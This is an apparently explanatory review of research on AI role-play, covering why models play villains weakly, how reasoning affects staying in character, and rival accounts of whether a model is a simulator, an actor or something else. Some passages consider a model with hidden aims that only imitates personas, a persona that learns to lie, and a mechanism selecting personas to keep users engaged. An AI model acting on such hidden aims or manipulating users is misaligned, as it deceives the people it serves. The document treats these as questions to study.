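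Even a clear slide toward the Assistant would fit several accounts of how a chat model plays Holmes. If the model is a simulator, post-training may have made the Assistant by far its most likely character, and each bland reply makes another more likely. If the Assistant is playing Holmes, it may be failing to keep up the role. If the model has settled dispositions of its own, they may affect its replies more as the instruction's influence weakens. The slide would count against the simpler view that post-training leaves a neutral simulator, which would favor the Assistant over Holmes only if something in the conversation did.

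## Does safety training or reasoning training make models worse at playing characters?

When a chat model plays a villain who turns reasonable halfway through a scene, its usual Assistant character may be influencing the role. Safety training teaches a model to refuse harmful requests and to be honest and considerate, which is roughly the opposite of how a villain like Professor Moriarty behaves. Reasoning training rewards a model for working through a problem in writing before it answers, which suits mathematics better than making threats in character. Either kind of training could make a model worse at playing characters. Several studies have found that models play bad people less faithfully than good ones, but they provide much less evidence about why.

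### Heroes, egoists and villains

Yi and colleagues built Moral RolePlay to test whether safety training gets in the way of playing villains. Gemini 2.5 Pro sorted characters from CoSER's novels into four moral levels:

- moral paragons, such as Jean Valjean in *Les Misérables*
- flawed but good characters
- egoists, who put their own interests first without necessarily wishing anyone harm
- villains, such as Joffrey Baratheon, the cruel young king in the *Game of Thrones* novels

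Villains made up only 2.6% of the full collection, so the researchers drew a balanced test set of 800 characters, 200 at each level, from 325 scenes. Average scores across all the models were 3.21 for paragons, 3.14 for flawed but good characters, 2.71 for egoists and 2.62 for villains. Nearly three quarters of the total drop comes between flawed but good characters and egoists, and villains scored only slightly lower than egoists.

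Models differed in how much they lost at that step. DeepSeek V3.1 with reasoning switched on lost 0.24, and Qwen3-Max lost 0.65. GLM-4.6 scored highest at playing villains, with 2.96, but ranked tenth on Arena, a public leaderboard where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers. Claude Opus 4.1 with reasoning tied for first on Arena and ranked 14th of 18 at playing villains.

Yi and colleagues take the Claude result as evidence for their explanation because Claude models have a reputation for strong safety training. But Claude's drop is not very unusual. Without reasoning, Claude Opus 4.1 scored 0.75 lower on villains than on paragons, Grok 4 Fast 0.72 lower and Qwen3-Max 0.71 lower. Claude Sonnet 4.5's drop was 0.64, close to the average of 0.59. Reputation is also weak evidence of how much safety training each model received.

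The results for individual traits only partly fit the explanation. On average, characters with negative traits lost 3.41 points, those with neutral traits 3.23 and those with positive traits 3.16. Among villains, the common traits with the largest losses included "hypocritical" (3.55), "deceitful" (3.54) and "selfish" (3.52), which training for honesty and helpfulness should discourage. But loyal villains lost 3.74 points, more than cruel ones (3.33), and even loyal paragons lost 3.43, although no developer trains a model to avoid loyalty.

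The same trait usually brought a larger penalty when the character was less moral. The penalty for "resilient", for example, was 2.93 for paragons and 3.22 for egoists. This suggests that the character as a whole matters more than any one trait.

The decline was also almost the same under both prompt wordings that Yi and colleagues compared, so the wording doesn't explain it. But this comparison can't rule out a biased judge or identify the cause.

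### Choosing between the role and decency

A model can sound like a ruthless banker and still make the decisions a kind one would. *RoleCDE* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2026) tests the decisions a model makes in character. It starts with about 8,000 one-sentence descriptions of people, such as a trade compliance officer. GPT-4o expanded each into a profile, wrote a situation for that person, and set a decent value against an opposing value that it assigned to the role. The benchmark has three dilemmas for each situation, 23,871 in total. The tested model picks one of two options and explains its choice, and an LLM judge records which side the model took and whether it weighed the other.

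Twelve of the 17 models chose the decent option more often than the option that fit their role. Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the role's option in 12.6% of dilemmas, 9.2% firmly and 3.4% after weighing both sides. GPT-4.1 had the highest share, 58.5%. DeepSeek V3 chose the role's option 51% of the time and its successor V3.2 23%, so the tendency can change a lot within one model family. The difficulty of the dilemma made little difference.

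The judging looks fairly sound. When four judges sorted the same set of answers, they classed between 9% and 13% as siding with the role. Three people who sorted a sample of 1,000 got almost the same proportions as the main judge, although this doesn't prove that they and the judge sorted individual answers the same way.

The dilemmas themselves are a bigger problem. In one, the profile describes a community leader who connects people in her neighbourhood and often reports local issues, but GPT-4o assigned her the value of putting personal gain above the community. Qwen2.5-7B had her put the neighbourhood first, which fits the description better than the assigned value does, and the benchmark counted this as a failure to follow the role. A low score may mean that the model resolved a contradiction sensibly. A model that is cautious in any single decision would also score low, so it would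 be useful to run the same dilemmas with no role assigned and compare the results.

### Rewriting a hero as a villain

Jun, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying and Mitigating Bottlenecks in Role-Playing Agents*, tried to isolate what makes a character hard to play. They wrote profiles for 211 characters using one template with 28 fields. Of these characters, 109 came from well-known films, dramas and animations, and 102 were invented. They compared famous characters with invented ones, profiles in the template with profiles in ordinary prose, and moral characters with immoral ones. Five open-weight models answered PersonaGym's questions and acted out scenes in CoSER's format, and GPT-4o judged the results.

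Fame and format made little difference once the profile was detailed, but every model did clearly worse with immoral characters. Models scored 0.20 to 0.35 lower on PersonaGym's five-point scale when playing them, and 5.9 to 9.2 points lower on CoSER's 100-point scale in scenes where most characters were immoral. PersonaGym's rubric rewards civil answers to provocation, which explains some of its gap. CoSER measures how human the characters seem, how well they match their profiles and how good the story is, and none of these measures directly rewards civility.

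Good and bad characters differ in more than morality, so Jun and colleagues also rewrote the same profiles, keeping details such as the character's identity and reversing the moral content of the rest. On CoSER, turning moral characters into immoral ones lowered Qwen3-235B's score by 22.17 points, but turning immoral characters into moral ones raised it by only 3.47.

This asymmetry suggests that rewriting a profile does some damage of its own. As a rough calculation, suppose that immorality costs M points and that rewriting costs R points in either direction:

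M + R = 22.17

M − R = 3.47

The part of the fall due to morality (M) is then 12.8, and the part due to the rewriting (R) is 9.4. For DeepSeek V3.2, they are 10.8 and 9.1. On these assumptions, morality matters a great deal, but the rewriting causes more than two fifths of the fall, perhaps because the new motives clash with the unchanged details.

Scores fell most steeply when a character's goals and moral outlook were immoral, and changed little with immoral versions of ordinary personality traits, so models seem to portray a villain's personality better than the villain's goals and morals.

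### Whether safety training is the cause

Yi and colleagues noticed that models often replace cunning with open aggression. Their main example is Claude Opus 4.1, which played the scheming queen Maeve as hostile. This would be surprising if safety training simply made characters nicer. Yi and colleagues suggest that safety training discourages deceptive language more than it discourages shouting.

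But subtle malice may just be hard to write. A schemer has to pursue a hidden aim, track what the other person knows, and avoid giving anything away too soon. Models are bad at withholding information even when playing harmless characters, as the tests of knowledge boundaries showed, and Maeve's worst mistake was giving away the location of the key. Francis Begbie, the openly violent brawler in *Trainspotting*, lost only 1.29 points on average, which fits both explanations.

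A character who schemes for kind reasons would help to show whether models struggle with scheming or with malice. Suppose a model plays a spy who charms and lies to a border guard to save a family. If it plays the spy as badly as it plays Maeve, the difficulty is scheming, but if it plays the spy well, the difficulty is more likely malice.

The judge's safety training may also contribute to the gap between moral and immoral characters, but Jun and colleagues checked their results with human raters. On a five-point scale, people rated Qwen3-8B's CoSER performances at 3.19 for moral characters and 2.69 for immoral ones. For Mistral Small, the ratings were 3.63 and 3.39. Only one person rated each performance, giving a single score for both fidelity and dialogue quality. Still, the judge's bias probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

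Jun and colleagues also found that when they made two models express the immoral parts of their profiles more strongly, GPT-4o, the judge, rated their fidelity higher. If GPT-4o were simply marking down immorality, its ratings would have fallen.

None of these studies compares the same model before and after safety training alone, so the effect of safety training can only be inferred. Jun and colleagues made the closest comparison, using OLMo 3.1 32B, an open model available at several stages of post-training. The earliest version they tested had been trained to imitate example dialogues. The next had also been trained with direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses pairs of answers to make the preferred kind more likely. The last had also been rewarded for solving tasks that a program can check, such as mathematics. The table shows the CoSER scores after each stage.

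| After training on | Overall, moral | Overall, immoral | Fidelity, moral | Fidelity, immoral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example dialogues | 19.70 | 15.37 | 15.88 | 13.44 |
| Preferred answers (DPO) | 25.42 | 17.79 | 16.67 | 7.01 |
| Checkable tasks | 26.81 | 20.28 | 15.24 | 7.58 |

Preference training nearly halved the fidelity of immoral characters to their profiles and barely changed that of moral ones. This is the best evidence that post-training causes some of the loss in fidelity. The overall score for immoral characters still rose, because their storyline score went from 26.66 to 39.95.

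Preference training could soften a villain for reasons other than safety, because the people and models that compare answers may also prefer friendlier, clearer or more thorough ones. Some of the overall gap was there before DPO. The earlier training on example dialogues could have contributed to it, but Jun and colleagues did not test the base model. They also tested whether the gap was significant at each stage, not whether it grew significantly, and the results come from only one model.

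A cleaner experiment would give two copies of the same checkpoint the same preference training, but remove every safety example from one copy's data. If only the copy trained with the safety examples got worse at playing villains, and both played the kind spy equally well, the result would directly support Yi and colleagues' explanation.

### What happens when a model reasons first

Many newer chat models write out their reasoning before they reply, and older models can do something similar when prompted to think step by step. In *Reasoning Does Not Necessarily Improve Role-Playing Ability*, Feng, Dou and Kong (2025) tested both kinds of reasoning with 24 models and six role-play benchmarks. For 17 of the models, they compared direct answers with step-by-step ones. Reasoning tended to lower scores on four benchmarks and raise them on the other two.

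They examined cases in which Qwen2.5-7B did worse with reasoning and identified two problems. In attention diversion, the model concentrates on solving the task and loses track of the role. In style drift, the orderly, formal prose of the reasoning carries over into the character's speech. A client might ask Holmes about the mud on his boots and get a numbered list of observations, or a sound explanation of soil types that doesn't sound like Holmes.

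Both problems are plausible, but the researchers found them by examining failures from one small model, which can't show how often they occur. Step-by-step reasoning also lowered Qwen2.5-72B's accuracy on CroSS-MR from 62.9% to 48.8%. Style drift can't explain that drop, because the model picks a character's motive from several options and writes no dialogue.

The same study includes a nearly matched pair of models, Llama 3.3 70B and a version that DeepSeek trained on reasoning traces from its own model R1 (a process called distillation). The table compares the original, the original with a step-by-step prompt, and the distilled version. For benchmarks with several parts, it shows the average.

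| Benchmark | Original, direct | Original, step by step | Distilled version |
|---|---|---|---|
| CroSS-MR (% correct) | 65.2 | 62.7 | 51.9 |
| SocialBench (of 100) | 85.8 | 89.9 | 89.5 |
| CharacterEval (of 5) | 2.90 | 2.70 | 2.63 |
| Harry Potter dialogues (word overlap) | 15.8 | 13.6 | 13.9 |
| InCharacter (of 1) | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.54 |
| RoleBench (word overlap) | 17.4 | 19.4 | 17.3 |

Feng and colleagues conclude that reasoning models are unsuitable for role-play, and that distilled versions are worse than the models they came from. For this pair, the distilled version did worse on most of the benchmarks but better on SocialBench. That improvement comes entirely from two English parts on which the original did oddly badly, so it may not mean much. Word overlap is also a crude measure, because it gives little credit to a good reply that is worded differently from the reference answer.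 The distilled version's 13-point drop on CroSS-MR is harder to dismiss.

### Training a model to reason in character

If ordinary reasoning pulls a model out of its role, reasoning in character might help it stay there. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *Thinking in Character* with a method called role-aware reasoning. To address attention diversion, they had a strong reasoning model write example replies with reasoning traces, instructing it to keep the character's emotions, experience, standpoint and motivation in view. Llama 3 8B then learned to imitate these examples.

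To address style drift, the researchers collected pairs of reasoning traces for the same scene, one factual and one that drew on the character. They trained Llama to prefer the factual trace in analytical scenes and the character-based trace in dramatic ones. When playing Holmes, the model could then reason coldly about a footprint but show more emotion when thinking about Moriarty.

The table gives average scores on CharacterBench, out of 5. All the versions trained on the same collection of role-play prompts.

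| Version of Llama 3 8B | Score |
|---|---|
| Trained on ordinary replies | 3.19 |
| The same, with a step-by-step prompt | 3.19 |
| Trained on ordinary reasoning traces and replies | 3.57 |
| The same, with reasoning suppressed | 3.49 |
| The same, forced to reason for longer | 3.05 |
| Trained with role-aware reasoning | 3.69 |

Role-aware reasoning did best, but ordinary reasoning traces provided most of the improvement, and most of that improvement remained when the model replied without reasoning first. The gain therefore came mainly from learning to write like the stronger model that produced the examples, and only a little from thinking before each answer.

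When the researchers forced the model to reason for longer, its score for keeping the character's attributes consistent fell from 4.14 to 2.58 on questions written to test this, and its score for stable morality rose from 4.78 to 4.96. Both changes are what one would expect if long reasoning returned the model to its Assistant persona. But the researchers extended the reasoning artificially, by inserting words such as "wait" where the model would have stopped, and a small model may have lost track of the role.

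Reasoning has no consistent effect on how well newer models play characters. In Moral RolePlay, Yi and colleagues tested seven models from 2025 with reasoning switched on and off. The average score changed by at most 0.05 at any moral level, but individual models differed. Grok 4 Fast improved at all four levels with reasoning, while Qwen3-Max's score for paragons fell from 3.19 to 2.83. Yi and colleagues suggest that reasoning may make models too cautious with characters who aren't benevolent, but differences this small are weak evidence for that.

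Zhang made the same comparison with seven open-weight models in 2026, measuring how often characters revealed speech they couldn't have heard or understood. When the speech was in a language the character didn't know, reasoning made almost no difference on average, though leakage from GLM-4.7-Flash rose from 63 to 89 points. When the character couldn't hear the speech, average leakage fell by 8.5 points, almost entirely because Qwen3.8-27B went from 73 to 18. That model also became better at using what its characters were allowed to know, so its improvement didn't come only from revealing less. Reasoning can evidently help a model keep to a character's point of view, but it didn't do so for most of these models.

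### Whose thoughts the trace contains

A model can reason as the character or about the character. For example, before a model playing Sherlock Holmes replies to a nervous client, its reasoning trace might read: "He has turned his ring twice since he sat down. The wife, then, and not the money." It might instead read: "The user wants Holmes. Holmes is observant, so I should include a deduction and keep the tone brisk." The first trace reads like Holmes's own thoughts and the second like an actor's notes, though both could lead to the same reply.

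The usual scores don't distinguish thinking as a character from thinking about one. Tang and colleagues had GPT-4o rate how closely each reasoning trace kept to the character's settings, and role-aware reasoning raised the average from 3.54 to 3.83 out of 5. Careful notes about Holmes could get full marks on that measure. *Improving General Role-Playing Agents via Psychology-Grounded Reasoning and Role-Aware Policy Optimization* (2026) says that "A flawed character should think like a flawed character" and describes a stricter rubric, under which the trace must keep the character's prejudices and blind spots.

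A reasoning trace in a character's voice may not show what the model treats as true. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) reports that models playing people from earlier eras often gave up those people's false beliefs when challenged, while still speaking in their voices. A model might likewise write Moriarty's thoughts fluently and then choose an action that Moriarty would never consider.

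Researchers could learn more by sorting reasoning traces by whether "I" means the character or the model, then comparing the replies that follow. Villains would be the most informative case. If caution makes models play villains badly, worries about harm should appear more often in the traces before the tamest performances. If the traces instead contain a good plan that the villain immediately reveals, the model has trouble being cunning.

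## What would good or bad role-play show about a simulator?

Chat models can sound much like Sherlock Holmes. They also give characters knowledge they couldn't have, play villains badly and fall out of character in long conversations. People can explain all of this whether or not they believe in a residual simulator. To tell which results should change anyone's mind, we need to know the rival accounts and what each would lead us to expect.

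### Who or what is playing Holmes

Marks and colleagues compare the possibilities mainly by how much agency each attributes to the model itself rather than its characters. They use "agency" to mean, roughly, having preferences about the future, reasoning about the consequences of actions, and acting to get the preferred outcome.

At one extreme, the operating system view holds that a residual simulator produces both the Assistant and Holmes. Scott Alexander took this view of ChatGPT. nostalgebraist came close to it in the discussion of *the void*, calling the model a simulator and loosely comparing the character to software running on hardware. Shanahan and colleagues describe base models in much the same way. On their account, a user who coaxes threats out of a model has found an unpleasant character and hasn't exposed an entity with its own agenda.

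A looser version of the operating system view lets post-training add some simple machinery. For example, a model trained never to produce sexual content might simulate its characters as before and then filter their words. Marks and colleagues still include this case because a filter has no goals. They think the strictest version, in which the chat model is purely a predictor, is too strong, partly because Claude's preferences influenced the result of a coin flip in text it wrote on the user's side of a conversation.

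Post-training might also create a router, a mechanism that selects which persona speaks. If a developer rewards a model for keeping users engaged, the model could learn to search its personas for one that holds a particular user's attention, even though none of those personas has the goal of keeping users engaged.

Marks and colleagues give another example with two personas, Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. If a developer trains the model to deny knowing what happened at the 2024 Olympics, Alice could learn to lie, or the router could switch to Bob, who honestly doesn't know. Role-play has the same ambiguity. When a model playing eleven-year-old Harry Potter correctly shows no knowledge of the flying car, a well-informed persona may be holding back, or the model may have selected a persona who has never heard of it.

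Second-order simulation puts an actor between the model and the character. Marks and colleagues discuss a version in which another human-like persona plays the Assistant. They distinguish faithful actors, who set their own aims aside while in character, from unfaithful ones, such as an actor playing Hamlet who uses the part to argue for higher actors' pay. In role-play, the Assistant would be the actor and Holmes the character. If the Assistant were a faithful actor, its Holmes could be indistinguishable from one the model produced directly.

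This account treats the Assistant as different from the other characters, which is disputed. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, describes the models people talk to as quasi-agents with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. In a debate on Twitter, he argued that "Claude doesn't role-play the assistant, it realizes the assistant." Jack Lindsey, who co-wrote the persona selection model, replied by asking what the model is doing when it writes John F. Kennedy's lines in a transcript. If it is role-playing Kennedy there, it would seem to be role-playing the Assistant too.

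*Role-playing vs Self-modelling*, which quotes this exchange, answers that a model's experience keeps confirming the belief that it is an AI assistant and would keep contradicting the belief that it is Kennedy. A model that believes it is an AI assistant finds the users, Python interpreters and memory files it expects, whereas one that believes it is Kennedy can't sign a check and understands far more languages than he did. The essay accepts that developers can choose many of the Assistant's traits freely, but argues that a capable model will tend toward an accurate picture of itself wherever it has evidence, so the Assistant is not a role in the same sense as Holmes.

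The opposite extreme from the operating system view is that the model has aims of its own and imitates characters when that is useful. This view is often pictured as a shoggoth, an alien creature wearing a friendly mask. Shanahan and colleagues reject the idea for base models. Marks and colleagues think it would be at odds with experience so far for a model to drop every persona and pursue alien goals, but they don't rule it out. Neural networks can learn to pursue goals without imitating anybody, since some have learned superhuman chess and Go through reinforcement learning alone.

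Finally, role-play may be a skill that post-training teaches, like writing a sonnet. Researchers who train models on role-play examples, as Tang and colleagues did with Llama, treat it as such a skill, whatever they think about simulators. The skill would still depend on pre-training, because most of a chatbot's knowledge of the world comes from there, as *Preface to Simulacra and Simulators* points out.

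It is unclear how much post-training can teach from scratch. Marks and colleagues cite one study in which models struggled to learn encryption schemes that were rare in their pre-training text, and another in which small models seemed to acquire a new ability to solve hard chess puzzles. They expect much longer post-training to give models more opportunity to develop agency that doesn't belong to any persona.

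Some critics doubt that these are the right alternatives. *I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety*, a post sceptical of using personas to make artificial superintelligence safe, compares the persona selection model's list of hypotheses to free association and expresses hope for a more thorough one. A commenter on the post argued that the distinction between a model and its personality matters less as the personality becomes more unified and coherent. That may be right for ordinary conversations, where the Assistant is the only character. Role-play is useful because the model has to play a different character, which could reveal a difference between the model and its usual personality.

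### What each account predicts

The table shows what each account suggests about five kinds of result. The entries are inferences from the accounts, not their supporters' published forecasts, and supporters could reasonably dispute some of them.

| Account | High fidelity | Knowledge leaks | Weak villains | Drift | Variety across samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictor with the Assistant as its default | Yes, if the model is strong | Where the prompt leaves the character's viewpoint unclear | Only if post-training made villains less likely | Toward whatever the conversation makes likely | As wide as the prompt allows |
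| The same, with an output filter | Yes, outside filtered subjects | The same | Yes, where the filter blocks a line | The same | Wide, with gaps |
| Mechanism that selects personas | Yes, while it selects Holmes | Sudden, when a better-informed persona takes over | Yes, if training favoured milder personas | In jumps | A few distinct versions |
| The Assistant acting a part | Yes, if it acts well | Yes, from the Assistant's knowledge | Yes, with the Assistant's manners | Gradual, toward the Assistant | Narrow, like one actor's reading |
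| Agent with its own aims | Yes, while imitation is useful | Unclear | Unclear | When its aims conflict with the role | Unclear |
| Skill taught in post-training | Yes, for familiar kinds of role | Yes, in unfamiliar cases | Yes, if training included few villains | Yes, in unusually long conversations | Narrow, around rewarded answers |

All the accounts predict high fidelity, at least from a strong model in ordinary conditions. The agent account makes the fewest predictions because it leaves the agent's goals unspecified. This is a weakness in a theory, but it also means that good benchmark scores can't remove the worry behind the account.

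Failures are more useful as evidence when they have a distinctive pattern. Yi and colleagues found that models often replace a villain's cunning with open aggression. A filter against violent or hateful language should remove the aggression and leave the cunning. A considerate Assistant acting the part should produce a villain who is too polite, but Claude snarled when it played Queen Maeve. Neither account explains this result well on its own, although a filter against deception might. If models are simply bad at scheming, the result is compatible with every account.

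In CHARM, GPT-5.5 handled modern gadgets well and unfamiliar people badly. A taught skill might produce this pattern if the training examples contained many obvious anachronisms and few unfamiliar people. But a predictor could also produce it, because in many stories a modern gadget baffles somebody from the past.

### How much a result should change our minds

Bayes' rule gives a way to calculate how much a result should count. For two accounts, it says:

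new odds = old odds × P(result | first account) / P(result | second account)

Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that the model is a predictor producing Holmes directly and that the Assistant is acting him. Suppose also that high fidelity has a probability of 0.9 if the model is a predictor and 0.8 if the Assistant is acting. After a high score, the probability that the model is a predictor is

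0.9 / (0.9 + 0.8) = 0.53.

So an excellent portrayal of Holmes raises this person's credence from 50% to 53%. The two inputs are invented, but only their ratio matters, so halving both would give the same answer.

A low score would be stronger evidence than a high one. Its probability is 0.1 if the predictor account is right and 0.2 if it is wrong, so a low score would reduce the predictor account to 33%. This figure is sensitive to the guess that a predictor has a 0.9 probability of high fidelity. If that probability were 0.85, the same low score would leave the account at 43%.

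Running more benchmarks adds less evidence than the number of tests suggests. Ten high scores, each with the ratio 0.9 to 0.8, would raise the probability to 76% if the results were independent under each account. They aren't independent, because the same model takes all ten tests, often with similar judges and some of the same famous characters. Once it has done well on a few, another high score is unsurprising under both accounts.

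A better test has a result that one account makes likely and the other makes unlikely. If the probabilities are 0.7 and 0.2, a positive result moves the predictor account from 50% to

0.7 / (0.7 + 0.2) = 0.78,

and a negative result moves it down to 27%. A single test of this kind does slightly more than the ten benchmarks did even on the generous assumption.

The 78% also depends on which accounts we compare. Suppose we add a third, a predictor with an output filter, that also has a 0.7 chance of a positive result. If all three accounts start with equal odds, a positive result puts each predictor account at 44% and the acting account at 12.5%. The acting account is now less likely, but we still can't tell whether there is a filter.

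### A good performance and an accurate distribution

Role-play benchmarks rarely test whether a model is a simulator, because they grade one performance at a time. The simulator claim is about all the continuations the model could have written and how probable each one was.

For example, a grateful client asks Holmes to name his fee. Suppose that in a large collection of Holmes stories and imitations, he charges his usual rate in 60% of such scenes, waives the fee in 30% and asks for a keepsake in 10%. Model A produces the three endings in those proportions. Model B has Holmes waive the fee 98% of the time and produces each of the other endings 1% of the time. All three endings suit Holmes, so a judge could give every reply from both models 5 out of 5.

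As simulators, though, the models are very different. A standard measure of the gap between two distributions, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is

D = Σ p(x) log₂ [p(x) / q(x)]

where p(x) is the share of scenes with ending x and q(x) is the probability the model gives it. D is zero for a perfect match. Here it is 0 bits for model A and about 3.4 bits for model B.

An accurate simulator could get a lower benchmark score. People have written parodies of Holmes and clumsy fan fiction as well as good stories, so a predictor given little context should sometimes produce a poor Holmes. A judge would mark those replies down. A model that always gives a polished performance would score higher but predict what people write less accurately. Users of a role-play app would probably prefer it too, so developers have good reason to push models that way in post-training.

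Repeating a benchmark doesn't fix this if the researchers only average the scores. PALATE's two attempts at each combination of user and character are too few to measure a distribution. CharacterJudge's ten scores are all for the same reply, so they measure how much the judge varies, not how much the model's replies would vary.

Regenerating a reply many times gives better evidence, and Shanahan and colleagues suggested it as a way to distinguish kinds of false statement. A model's answers should vary widely if it is making something up, but stay much the same if it is playing an honest character with outdated information. For instance, a model trained before Argentina won the 2022 World Cup might keep naming France as the champions. A deceptive character's answers could be just as steady within one conversation, so Shanahan and colleagues proposed comparing conversations in which the user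 knows different things. A dishonest car dealer would lie about a car's age to a buyer who knows only its mileage, and about its mileage to a buyer who knows only its age.

The same method can show how much of Holmes a model has fixed in advance. A model playing Holmes should give his address as Baker Street every time. The stories never name his first schoolteacher, so a simulator that keeps every possibility open should give many different names across a hundred fresh conversations. If nearly all the conversations produce the same invented name, the model has fixed one particular version of Holmes, which would fit an actor's set reading or a trained habit better than such a simulator.

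Varied role-play is evidence of a simulator only if the variation matches what the prompt leaves open, because a developer can increase variety just by making the choice of tokens more random. Researchers have measured a loss of variety after post-training, but this doesn't by itself rule out a simulator. On the persona selection model, post-training is evidence about which character the model should produce, so a predictor might correctly predict that users want one kind of Holmes.

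### What a failure shows

Suppose a character in a story says that water boils at 50°C. Marks and colleagues give three possible explanations. The author may have wanted the character to make a mistake, may not have known better, or may have chosen the number for another purpose, such as sending readers a coded message. Only the third would be evidence that the author was doing something other than portraying the character.

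The same explanations are possible when a model playing Sherlock Holmes mentions DNA evidence. The prompt may have suggested a present-day Holmes, like the one in the BBC's *Sherlock*. The model may have lost track of the year. Or the line may have come from something unrelated to portraying Holmes, such as a trained tendency to give the most helpful answer. Only the last explanation counts against the simulator, and the transcript may look the same in all three cases.

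Marks and colleagues explain many odd errors as a model "trying, but failing" to simulate the Assistant. When they asked Claude Haiku 4.5 whether 3 + 5 = 8, it said no, then yes, then apologised. They guess that the model was combining two versions of the Assistant, one that answers no to simple arithmetic questions and one that knows arithmetic. Role-play of a villain could fail the same way if the prompt asks for cruelty and post-training has made kindness likely. The villain might then be incoherent even though the model was doing nothing but prediction.

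A simulator can also produce a good villain, but a filter may remove the best lines before the user sees them. A poor performance may also be due to the prompt, since Zhang found that changing only its layout could make the same model look either excellent or hopeless.

But if a weak model, a filter or a bad prompt can excuse any failure, no failure will count against the simulator, so researchers need to test each excuse separately. CHARM comes close to doing this. GPT-5.5 often gave answers that it had separately identified as beyond the character's knowledge, so it could identify the boundary but may have failed to apply it while in character. A safety filter is also an unlikely explanation, because refusing to say who taught Beth Harmon chess is harmless.

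The prompt could still explain the failure. Asking GPT-4o about the boundary earlier in the same conversation made it far more likely to respect that boundary. If GPT-5.5 still answered under that prompt and several others, the failure would be much harder to reconcile with a simulator.

A role-play failure can be much stronger evidence against a simulator if researchers have ruled out a weak model, a filter and a bad prompt as the cause. Suppose that without these checks, a failure has a probability of 0.5 if the model is a simulator and 0.6 if it isn't. Starting from even odds, a failure lowers the probability that the model is a simulator to 45%. With the checks, the two failure probabilities might be 0.1 and 0.5, and the same failure would lower the probability of a simulator to 17%.

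Changing the default character would be another way to tell the accounts apart. In the discussion of *the void*, a commenter proposed training a model to be Abraham Lincoln, using everything he wrote as the standard for its answers, to see whether a character based on a real, coherent person would avoid problems that the Assistant has. Such a model would also be well suited to role-play tests. If characters drift toward whichever persona post-training has made the default, the model should gradually start to sound like Lincoln when it plays Holmes. If it starts to sound like an AI assistant instead, that would support the argument in *Role-playing vs Self-modelling* that developers can't freely choose a model's picture of itself.

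Lincoln also died 22 years before Sherlock Holmes first appeared in print. Researchers could ask the model to play Holmes and give it only his name. If Lincoln were acting the part, he would have to ask who Holmes was. If the model played a convincing Holmes, but did not know who Holmes was when answering as Lincoln, that would suggest it was producing Holmes directly.

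## How much of a character's behaviour comes from the persona and how much from the model?

Suppose a model playing Sherlock Holmes finds a suspect's desk unlocked and leaves it shut. The restraint might come from the persona, or the model might leave the desk shut whatever character it plays. Researchers can investigate by removing Holmes's description from the prompt and rerunning the scene. The model's behaviour without the description is the model default, and any difference between that and Holmes's behaviour may be due to the persona.

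### Removing a persona in the middle of a story

*ANIMASK* (September 2026) makes this comparison at 3,846 decisions. The researchers took 20 English short stories and 20 unpublished Chinese drama scripts, and checked that the tested models had not memorized them. They stopped each story 50% to 70% of the way through and wrote a persona for each main character, covering traits, speech, relationships, private knowledge and goals. Six models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, each played the main characters from that point. A separate model decided the outcome of each action and played the minor characters, but nothing steered the plot toward the original ending.

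A judge model picked out the decisions that mattered and gave each action one of five labels, from weakest to strongest:

- **yield:** give way or drop a plan
- **hold:** wait, watch or put off acting
- **press:** pursue a goal by ordinary means, such as asking or negotiating
- **oppose:** openly refuse, accuse or make demands
- **cross:** cross a line through force, threats, theft, deception or rule-breaking

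The judge also read the persona and the situation, without seeing the action, and named the label the persona called for. It could add a neighbouring label if the persona clearly supported it. These one or two labels are the persona's range. Finally, the tested model made the decision again with the persona replaced by the sentence "You are a character in this story."

In one story, two restorers, Caspar and Nell, want to leave a manor, but its owner orders them into separate rooms. Caspar's persona puts loyalty above comfort, so the judge expected him to oppose the owner, and GPT-5.5 had him refuse. Without the persona, the model had him walk toward his assigned room while looking for exits, which counts as pressing.

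### Adherence and efficacy

Let I be the persona's range, y the label of the action taken with the persona, and y⁰ the label without it. The two main measures are:

Adherence = P(y is in I)

Efficacy = P(y is in I, and y⁰ ≠ y)

Adherence is the share of decisions that fit the persona. Efficacy is the share that fit the persona and had a different label without it, as Caspar's refusal did. The researchers calculated both from the 2,824 decisions made by characters who had passed a series of interviews about who they were. For every 100 of GPT-5.5's decisions, the results were:

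| | Same label without the persona | Different label without the persona |
|---|---|---|
| Within the persona's range | 69 | 17 |
| Outside the persona's range | 6 | 8 |

Adherence is therefore 69 + 17 = 86%, and efficacy is 17%. A benchmark that measured only fidelity would report the 86% without showing that 69 of those 86 percentage points come from actions that would have had the same label anyway. The other models' adherence was between 80% and 86%. Their efficacy was between 16% and 18%, except for Gemini 3.7 Flash at 7%.

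A persona may affect behaviour even when the label stays the same. More than half the time, the personas called for pressing, a label that covers many different actions. Holmes might ask a suspect about cigar ash with his persona and about an alibi without it, and both would count as pressing.

The replay also keeps the character's name, location, memories and everything that has happened so far. If Holmes has been baiting a suspect for ten rounds and the replay removes his persona in the eleventh, the earlier rounds still contain the baiting, and the model can continue it. The researchers therefore treat efficacy as a lower bound on the share of decisions the persona changed and adherence as an upper bound. For GPT-5.5, the true share could be anywhere from 17% to 86%.

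Even the lower bound is uncertain, because a model may choose differently by chance when it replays a decision. The researchers didn't replay decisions with the persona still in place, so nobody knows how often the label would have changed anyway. If it changed one time in ten, chance could account for a good part of the 17%. Labelling errors can also make a decision appear to change. Three of the paper's authors labelled a sample that deliberately included many disagreements between persona and default. Their labels gave an efficacy of 18%, compared with 25% from the judge's labels on the same decisions.

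GPT-5.5 also played all 40 stories without personas from the start. The judge compared the characters' interview answers about their traits with the missing personas and gave them an average of 79 out of 100, against 96 for characters who had personas. So GPT-5.5 could work out much of a character from the memories and the story, although its portrayals became less accurate as the replay went on.

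### Stories that don't finish

The replayed stories tended to stall. In one script, a secretary receives an offer that would save her cousin. In the original, she accepts it and is engaged two years later. In all six models' replays, she has neither accepted nor refused by the end.

The judge scored how nearly each story had settled its central tension. Of the 40 originals, 39 (98%) received at least 6 out of 7, compared with 44 of the 240 replays (18%). By a separate measure, only 7 of the replays ended with a goal achieved.

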